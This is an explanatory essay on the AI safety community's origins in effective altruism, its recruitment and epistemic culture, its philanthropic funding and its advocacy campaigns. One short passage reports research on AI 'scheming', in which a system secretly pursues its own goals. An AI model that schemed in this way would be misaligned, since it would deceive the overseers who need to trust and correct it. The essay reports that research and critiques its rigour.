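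Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student in Europe, disputes the view that effective altruism came to AI risk late. She distinguishes a public movement concerned with poverty from a core concerned with AI and transhumanism. She writes in an abstract, reposted by the forum user blakestaceyMA, that the AI agenda was there from the start, "hidden in plain sight". Karnofsky's refusal in 2011 does not fully support either account. He told MIRI that he agreed with many of its most controversial views, which fits Gleiberman's account, but he still would not recommend giving it money. The ideas seem to have been present years before the movement's institutions acted on them.

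### Four sites of an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the field in 2022. They published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Ahmed explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started with the people and projects funded by the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived grant-maker, and looked at who these people were and what they read. According to an abstract from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they analysed four sites: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

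Ahmed's team calls the people they studied an "epistemic community", meaning one that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Political scientists often use the term more strictly. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) quotes a definition that requires "recognised expertise and competence" and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The team wanted to know how people with a moral conviction come to hold that kind of authority.

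80,000 Hours, a career advice service within effective altruism, compares the world's problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Judgments of importance depend on moral views, and a longtermist will rate hardly anything above extinction. AI safety also scored well on neglectedness because few people worked on it. The result looks like a measurement, although it rests partly on a moral judgment. The website also has a job board, with openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. After a few years in one of those jobs, a reader of the site is an AI expert by most people's standards. Ahmed remarks that AI safety is no longer neglected, and asks what the community will do with its power.

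The forums do something similar for research. Members post work there without peer review, and others build on it quickly. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must first earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. Transformer reports that the moderators don't regard a paid job in alignment as enough.

Forecasters attach dates and probabilities to the moral concern by estimating when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to end in disaster. Online platforms pool these estimates into a single figure, which journalists and officials can repeat without the assumptions behind it. Ahmed adds that the field has its own polling organisations, which send the media and policymakers figures on how many people think AI will kill everyone. *Activism by the AI Community* lists respected quantitative data among the conditions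 that make an epistemic community persuasive. Some insiders have distrusted the numbers. Taillandier and colleagues cite a 2015 Open Philanthropy analysis which concluded that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs. One advantage of forecasts over moral arguments is that they can be proved wrong by a known date.

Research papers turn concern about extinction into named technical problems. MIRI and the Oxford institute emphasised the terms "alignment" and "corrigibility" (how readily a system lets people correct it), and Campos and Schiff find that researchers still use them. Once a paper has defined a problem, other researchers can cite the definition and propose solutions, and newcomers encounter the term as settled vocabulary. Ahmed complains that the terms are too vague for anyone to say when a system has become safer. She grants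 that the work has produced some useful technical fixes, but wonders why ordinary product engineering needs a story about saving humanity.

The sponsor of a prize chooses the question and the judges, and the money attracts people who would not otherwise have thought about the question. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for essays that would substantially change its own estimates about advanced AI. The fund assumed that such estimates were worth having, but it was also offering to pay people to prove it wrong, which a closed sect would not typically do.

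None of this is unique to AI safety. Cancer researchers also have prizes and career advice, and Ahmed says the AI safety community has used philanthropies, think tanks and polls as their designers intended. The study, by choice, does not examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so it has no comparison group. It can describe how one community grew, but not whether another shrank as a result. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, asks how much "oxygen" the movement's congressional fellowships take up, but the study has no data on such displacement.

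Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that they wanted a place to publish papers on power that computing conferences had been reluctant to accept, and that the contributors took part in reviewing one another's work. The critique of a tight-knit group that relies on its own members' judgement therefore came out of a fairly tight-knit process itself, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

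### A student's path into the field

Ahmed's team open their paper with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the AI safety community's forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the same community is shaping how companies, universities and governments think about AI.

Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, tells the stories of real recruits. Asya works at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, on a team that funds recruitment and training. One of these recruits, Catherine, took a route towards policy:

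1. Before university, Catherine found 80,000 Hours while searching the internet for career advice, then read *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to effective altruism.
2. In Oxford's student effective altruism group, Catherine helped to run the programme and made friends who cared about AI safety. They argued about it a good deal, and the arguments got Catherine interested.
3. Someone in the group recommended a summer fellowship, which meant several months of thinking about AI safety in the company of others doing the same.
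4. A second fellowship, at the research organisation GovAI, introduced Catherine to more people in the field and helped her form her own views.
5. As graduation approached, Catherine wanted to work on AI governance and applied to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy, the funder Catherine applied to, also pays for 80,000 Hours and for university groups, the kinds of organisation through which she first got involved. Nobody had to demand belief in extinction risk at any stage. Each step required a little more time than the last and put her among people who took the subject a little more seriously.

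Asya's team tried to measure how common such paths are. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation the team was funding. A quarter named a university group and 20 percent named 80,000 Hours, while 11 percent named Yudkowsky's writing and 4 percent Bostrom's. Personal contact apparently influences more careers than books do, although the groups also hand out the books. One recruit was given *Superintelligence* in the first week of university and now runs an AI safety organisation.

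These figures probably overstate the effect of recruitment. The sample leaves out people who went to a reading group, weren't persuaded and went into other fields, and the funder that asked the questions had an interest in the answers. One of the people Asya quotes credits a grant and the GovAI fellowship with a faster start, but would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway.

Asya is open about the purpose of this recruiting. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field for life has roughly doubled their own contribution, so recruiting may achieve more than research. Critics could take that as a confession, but a member would say that anyone who believes a problem is urgent ought to look for help, as nurses' unions and churches do. The recruitment can also look very ordinary. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes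 the first meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived effective altruism club, where there was cheap pizza and the president struggled to get the slides to work.

Ahmed describes most of her interviewees as very earnest. How they came to believe in the risk affects how much weight to give to the number of believers, though it doesn't settle whether the risk is real. The agreement of a thousand people is some evidence for an argument if they each examined it, but much less if most of them picked it up from friends.

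Some members worry about this. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people may accept the conclusions even if they only skimmed the readings or noticed that they were confused. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* objects that careers advisers "shuttle" newcomers towards the causes the movement currently favours, and argues that most newcomers should not drop their existing plans straight away.

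There is also some evidence that people changed their minds without a fellowship. Ahmed says that after ChatGPT appeared, many sceptics on the fringes of these communities suddenly became very concerned. Proponents would predict this if the technology itself is persuasive, but people on the fringes had already heard the arguments, so it isn't a clean test.

### Experts in a field without experts

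Taillandier and colleagues at Cambridge, Birmingham and Oxford asked how effective altruists come to speak with authority on subjects they never trained in. They combined three interview studies, on tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and transhumanism and existential risk. The last drew on 46 interviews in California and England between 2016 and 2021, and the team added 15 more on AI safety.

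Tropical diseases are the simplest example of the method. Health campaigners had invented the label "neglected tropical diseases" to distinguish illnesses such as leprosy from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which received far more money. Max Dalton, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had no experience in the field, changed what "neglected" meant by putting both groups into one calculation, on the grounds that the better-funded three were underfunded as well. The charity Giving What We Can used his work to justify its rankings.

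Many effective altruists know how this looks, and one asked the researchers how far "a smart but non-expert person" can get by reading. Reading is sometimes not enough. In 2012 Giving What We Can had to revise its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of deworming pills after reviewers outside the movement found serious errors in the underlying figures. The correction was possible because doctors had given people the pills and counted the results.

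AI safety has no equivalent of those trials. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction would be a unique event, so funders have to rely on indirect indicators, and their choice of indicators depends on what they already believe about AI. They also note that the movement predates university courses and credentials in the subject, so funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence.

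In 2011 Karnofsky counted it against MIRI that few of the people who "ought to know better" had endorsed its mission. By 2016 he had decided there were no such people, and their absence now counted in MIRI's favour. He wrote that no academic field was the place to go for expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

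He may well have been right about the state of the field. But Open Philanthropy had reached its new position partly through informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public, and talking to them was a questionable way to find out whether the alarm was justified.

Money explains only some of the choices described in these interviews. A computer science professor said he avoided AI safety because he would lose funding and could no longer support as many students. A graduate student had at first rejected the arguments because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with the value of future lives. His reason was moral rather than technical, which fits Ahmed's account. Both men, however, saw AI safety as a topic people chose for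 moral reasons.

Effective altruists also disagreed about it among themselves. A researcher at Open Philanthropy saw a "disconnect" between leaders who had moved towards existential risk and the rest of the community. Another interviewee, who still gave mostly to a malaria charity, compared longtermist calculations to "magic numbers". Taillandier and colleagues treat these disagreements as a sign that the practice is contested, not that it is fundamentally irrational. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found that they too disagreed more than outsiders might suppose about how things could go wrong and what to do about it.

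### Speed and insularity

Transformer's article on the field's insularity focuses on what happened after AI safety researchers built their own institutions instead of joining universities. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

AI safety researchers at first had little choice but to work apart from mainstream academia. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". The researchers continued to work apart even after academics became more accepting. When Krueger asked those outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

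AI safety researchers' best defence for working outside peer review is that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years in other fields. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years cannot wait that long. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing staff for a new team, finds it much easier to hire people he already knows than to vet strangers from the internet.

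Funders, researchers and company staff in AI safety share offices and sometimes marry one another, and the drawback is that friends check friends' work. Transformer cites a paper on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares such research to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when committed researchers read too much into what the animals did. It treats the risk as serious and calls for stricter experiments for that reason.

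Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do) "misguided", and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces about 115 organisations and 17 lines of research, gives some reason to doubt that grant-makers were responsible. Interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That sum excludes what Anthropic spends on its own researchers, so Hendrycks could still be right about the company.

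A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This complicates the article's own accusation of "safety-washing", which is that companies promote warnings because warnings sell. Perhaps executives like to talk about catastrophe in general but would rather their staff did not publish the details.

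Outsiders find the field hard to enter even when people in it want them to join. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, policy and technology. They described moving into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. The community seems to be better at training twenty-year-olds than at integrating people who already have their own ways of judging evidence.

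It is also unclear how much influence all this has given the community. Ahmed told Hendrix in May 2024 that the community had been "extraordinarily effective" in influencing the media and policy. Frazier (2024) was more cautious in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, published the same month, after a group of US senators released a plan for AI. The plan had a section on risks but drew headlines for its focus on innovation.

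*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds directly to Ahmed's study and suggests a code of practice as a remedy. The code would require researchers to document their claims, publish the materials behind them and disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. People outside the community could then challenge its findings without first earning trust on a forum, but they would still have no part in deciding which dangers the community studies.

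## Funding records

A few funders have strongly influenced which dangers the AI safety community studies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a public guide for grant seekers, covers 13 of them. Their figures total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
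| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32M | about $138M |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 money. Its share looks likely to fall in 2026, but only if the other funders give what they plan to, and some of those plans are uncertain. The $200 million figure for Longview, which advises rich donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit across all its causes, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but had not published a list of recipients by November.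 If the other twelve funders gave only half of what they expect to, Coefficient Giving's share would be 70 percent.

The figures for 2025 are firmer, though they depend on what counts as AI safety. Manifund reached $409 million by adding together two Coefficient Giving funds, one for advanced AI ($324 million) and one for opportunities in global catastrophic risk ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's own total, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field, which makes its share 69 percent. The figure in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's row is slightly too high, because only about $29 million of the $34 million that the fund recommended in 2025 was for AI. Roughly $2.6 million was for biosecurity, and the rest was for other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting.

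Some money also appears in the list twice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and is listed separately. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps affect the results much. The list leaves out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so the 72 percent is a share of these funders' grants, not of all spending on AI safety.

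The money looks even more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by organisation. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and the investor Jaan Tallinn is paying the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. But Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

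Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is nearly as much as it committed to the whole field in 2024.

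Campos and Schiff worry that close friendships between funders and AI executives could stop funders from backing work that the companies would find too hostile. Funders also have financial ties to the companies. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz's early stake in Anthropic would probably be worth billions when the company went public in November 2026. A month earlier, Coefficient Giving had said that by default it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, would donate any equity from their investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy grants independent of those companies' fortunes.

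### From $9 million to $1 billion

The AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy alone gave about $46 million in 2023, and Campos and Schiff report that its total grants to the field had reached $330 million by then. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

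The jump from 2023 to 2024 may be partly due to different counting methods, since the $46 million is a tally of published grants while the later figures are the foundation's own totals. The recent figures also include money promised for grantees to spend over several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Even so, the foundation's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years.

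For a few months in 2022 the field seemed to have a second big funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund that February to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns. The fund hoped to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. In November FTX went bankrupt after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned, many grantees never received money they had been counting on, and bankruptcy administrators pressed some charities to return money they had already received. The collapse also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Campos and Schiff cite the scandal as an example of what can happen to a movement that relies on a few rich donors instead of a broad base.

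The timing of the funding fits poorly with the theory that money put extinction risk on the agenda. Most of the money came after the release of ChatGPT, the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the first government summit. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about three times as much in 2026 alone as it had given the field by 2023.

But some of the early grants had large effects. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and says that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them in government institutes. Coefficient Giving cites MATS as proof that the benefits of early grants compound. Critics could also cite it as an example of how a small amount of money can staff a field before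 others notice it.

The next large increase in funding may come from the AI companies' own founders and staff. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that public offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety. If a lot of it does, the field's income will depend on the success of the companies it is supposed to keep in check.

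### Money for AI ethics and community-led work

Critics who say that extinction risk has taken the available funding rarely give a figure for AI ethics. The field has no well-known equivalent of Manifund's list, and compiling one would be harder. A civil rights group may fight a facial recognition system out of its general budget. Universities pay the salaries of many people who study algorithmic discrimination, and public research councils spread their grants across law, sociology and computer science. There is therefore no reliable ratio of safety funding to ethics funding, and comparing philanthropic grants alone probably understates ethics funding.

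The best partial comparison is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced the five-year initiative in October 2025. It covers democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Spread evenly, the money comes to $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what Manifund's funders gave in 2025 and about a twentieth of what they expect to give in 2026.

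The comparison is rough. Humanity AI funds more than AI ethics, since its first recipients include the Council on Foreign Relations and a journalism centre. It is also only one source of money for such work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* notes that it wasn't the first coalition that year to try to keep ordinary people from being left behind. But the $500 million includes grants that the ten foundations make from their own budgets under the coalition's themes, some of which they might have made anyway.

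The coalition's shared fund is much smaller. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the fund first awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open call. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including Timnit Gebru's DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government. The remaining $3 million went to a project, led by the research group Data & Society, to give communities a voice in how people build and use AI. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone was 20 times the initial $8 million.

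Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) sought work in which the people most affected by AI set the goals. The call, which closed in October 2026, offered between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years. It limited applicants to projects on education, labour or culture and ruled out proposals that were only research. It also accepted only American organisations working with American communities, so groups in other countries could not apply, however much AI affected them.

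Funding records for Indigenous-led projects are even sparser. The Ford Foundation doesn't describe any of Humanity AI's first grantees as Indigenous-led. A cultural or language project by a Native American group could fit the open call, but the coalition did not make Indigenous work a separate category. Public funders have sometimes done more. In 2023 a Canadian government research fund awarded about C$23 million over six years to Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led programme of AI research. One large grant is little evidence of the overall level of support, and a total for all Indigenous-led AI work would have to include records from public funders in several countries.

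Some funding for communities isn't for studying AI's harms. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, after a first $50 million in 2025. Recipients can spend the money as they like and don't have to use any particular product, but the fund's main purpose is to help them explore what AI could do for their work. A total of "community AI" grants could easily include both this money and DAIR's $500,000, though only DAIR's is clearly for challenging the industry.

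### Whether the money was diverted

On these figures, work on extinction risk and related dangers dominates disclosed philanthropic funding for AI. Whether this funding displaced work on AI ethics depends on where the money would otherwise have gone.

Effective altruists disagree about what difference their own grants made, even when the amount is undisputed. Campos and Schiff describe a long-running, unresolved argument over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. Some people in the movement think the grant sped up a dangerous technology. Its defenders say that OpenAI would have raised the money from someone else, and that the grant at least bought some influence over safety.

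Coefficient Giving's way of choosing causes suggests that most of this money would never have gone to AI ethics, which is the natural reply to the charge of diversion. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith that the foundation doesn't spend more on American democracy because other causes are more neglected. It looks for problems with very high stakes that few others fund, which is how it came to support both AI safety and farm animal welfare.

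The foundation's other spending supports this reply. It gave over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and the main alternatives to AI safety were global health and farm animals. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised that year's commitment to the health charities GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. If AI safety took money from another cause at Coefficient Giving, that cause was therefore most likely something like malaria prevention. Such a loss would harm poor countries, although critics usually describe a different harm. Coefficient Giving admits that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", but nearly all its funds had larger budgets in 2026 than before.

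Some of the money might have gone unspent. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which urges people to apply for jobs at the foundation, says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars in an account for another year. A recruiter has reason to overstate the shortage, but the claim is consistent with the foundation's repeated complaint that it lacks staff time.

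None of the ten foundations that founded Humanity AI is among the 13 funders on Manifund's list, so the growth in one group's giving did not come directly out of the other's budget. General alarm about AI may have helped bring the coalition about, in which case AI ethics benefited from that alarm. But without totals for earlier years, nobody can tell how much of the $500 million is new.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, as Ahmed remarked, AI safety is no longer neglected. A funder looking for an AI problem with few backers in 2026 might well choose discrimination in welfare systems over a field with an expected $1.85 billion in funding. Second, although Coefficient Giving can still prefer safety because of the stakes, AI ethics researchers dispute those stakes.

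The reply also suits some funders better than others. Schmidt Sciences supports many kinds of academic AI research, and the OpenAI Foundation funds medicine and civil society as well as safety, so either could plausibly have spent its safety money on studies of bias or surveillance. Together they supplied about 2 percent of the listed total in 2025, but they account for about 15 percent of what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. It is therefore more reasonable to suspect that new safety funding was diverted from other concerns than that older funding was.

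Funding can also draw people away from a subject even if that subject's own grants are unchanged. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A computer scientist who takes one of these grants might otherwise have joined an AI company or audited hiring software.

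## Advocacy organisations and their campaigns

Donors who worry about extinction pay for campaigning as well as research. From 2023 on, organisations that shared their concern published open letters, placed staff in government offices, lobbied and protested. Their critics and parts of the AI industry also ran campaigns. It is much easier to show that campaigners had access to a newspaper or a senator's office than that they had influence, meaning that someone there did something they would not otherwise have done.

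### The pause letter and the first reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs would write shared safety rules with independent experts, and outsiders would audit compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs and losing "control of our civilization", but did not mention extinction.

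The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with three researchers at DeepMind. Some early signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. After the fake signatures appeared, the institute began to verify new names. The total eventually reached 31,810, but Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the call.

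Musk's involvement in the letter made people suspicious. His foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and a few months after the letter he announced his own AI company, xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was not aimed at any one company.

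Four researchers whose work the letter cited objected within days. One of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, told Reuters that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. The other three published a formal reply with Angelina McMillan-Major, their co-author on the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a critique of large language models.

In that reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) named three harms that AI was already doing: companies exploited workers and took other people's data, synthetic media spread prejudice and polluted public information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who think of a chatbot as a mind may trust its output and blame it for failures that are the responsibility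 of the company that built it. They wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering what the models generate.

Gebru and her co-authors wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. This is an overstatement, because the signatories asked for liability and for watermarking, which she and her co-authors had recommended in 2021. But the signatories did not mention exploited workers or artists, and they left the safety rules to labs and experts. The reply is therefore stronger on who gets a say than on which topics the letter left out.

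The two groups could have campaigned together for several of the same rules. Instead, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the letter brought a "nascent, identity-based conflict" into the open.

### From one sentence to a proposed ban

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* condensed the message into a single sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers kept the statement short to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared that concern. Researchers who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule could now point to eminent colleagues who had signed.

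The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading labs as signatories to the statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories.

Unlike the pause letter, the sentence contained no demand, so a chief executive could sign it and still start training a larger model. A commentary in Fortune (2023) objected that AI could threaten a whole society without being able to end it, as social media had done by weakening social bonds and harming young people's mental health. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had said in the press release that governments and companies also needed to deal with immediate risks such as misinformation, but the sentence that people signed did not mention this.

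The Future of Life Institute went much further in October 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The call drew support from well beyond AI research. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, had signed. Other signatories included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope and five Nobel laureates. The petition had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015.

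The institute released a poll on the same day. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reported that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised the poll by saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, which counts everyone who was unsure or wanted only light regulation as an opponent of the race.

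While companies kept trying to build superintelligence, the institute took up more ordinary concerns. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules, and Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners). In 2023 it had written a joint letter with Encode Justice, a group founded by young activists and now called Encode, asking for three American policies that covered both present harms and emerging threats. At least one organisation known for warning about extinction therefore also works on present harms, though these projects do not show how it divides its budget.

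### Fellows in government offices

Most people who read the letters never heard of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and finds them jobs in American policy. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023):

1. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works and how to write for officials.
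2. They talk to congressional offices, government departments and think tanks until a fellow and a host choose each other.
3. They work for the host full-time for one or two years while Horizon pays them. Most earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised an October 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen such fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing Congress's inquiry into AI with three senators, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI. Others worked in the departments of defence, state and homeland security. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay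 staff in this way, but many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had backed OpenAI and had strong views about which risks mattered.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, works independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who wants the fellowship to produce a particular policy. Fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. One fellow had audited AI tools for equity, and another had helped run the government's programme of free home Covid tests and masks.

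Later reporting supports part of this reply. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. But a funder doesn't need to instruct people who already agree with it, and the fellowship is a natural next step for someone who came to AI policy through a student group or a reading list. Zwetsloot's assurances concern what happens after Horizon chooses its fellows, but who applies matters just as much.

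The Washington Examiner used the word "influence" in its headline, but most of its evidence concerns access. Its best example is Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would make American chipmakers offer their most advanced chips to American customers before foreign ones. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Even if the fellow had, Banks might have introduced the same bill without help, because opponents of China in Congress favour restrictions on chip exports for their own reasons. Earlier drafts showing the fellow's changes would be better evidence of influence, as would a comparison of how similar senators acted with and without a fellow.

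The access that fellowships provide can also last. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to attract donors, says that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. By July 2026 Horizon was recruiting for placements in 2027, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026) told students that nearly all fellows find a host.

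Others besides Horizon's fellows had access. Fidutam, a civil society group with more than 1,500 members, gave Schumer's AI forums a statement. Its *AI Insight Forum Statement* argued that dealing with AI's current problems would also serve long-term safety. The technology industry had far more money than either group. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying on all issues in 2022, while Open Philanthropy spent almost $3 million on that year's Horizon fellows.

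### Unions and rights groups outside the summit

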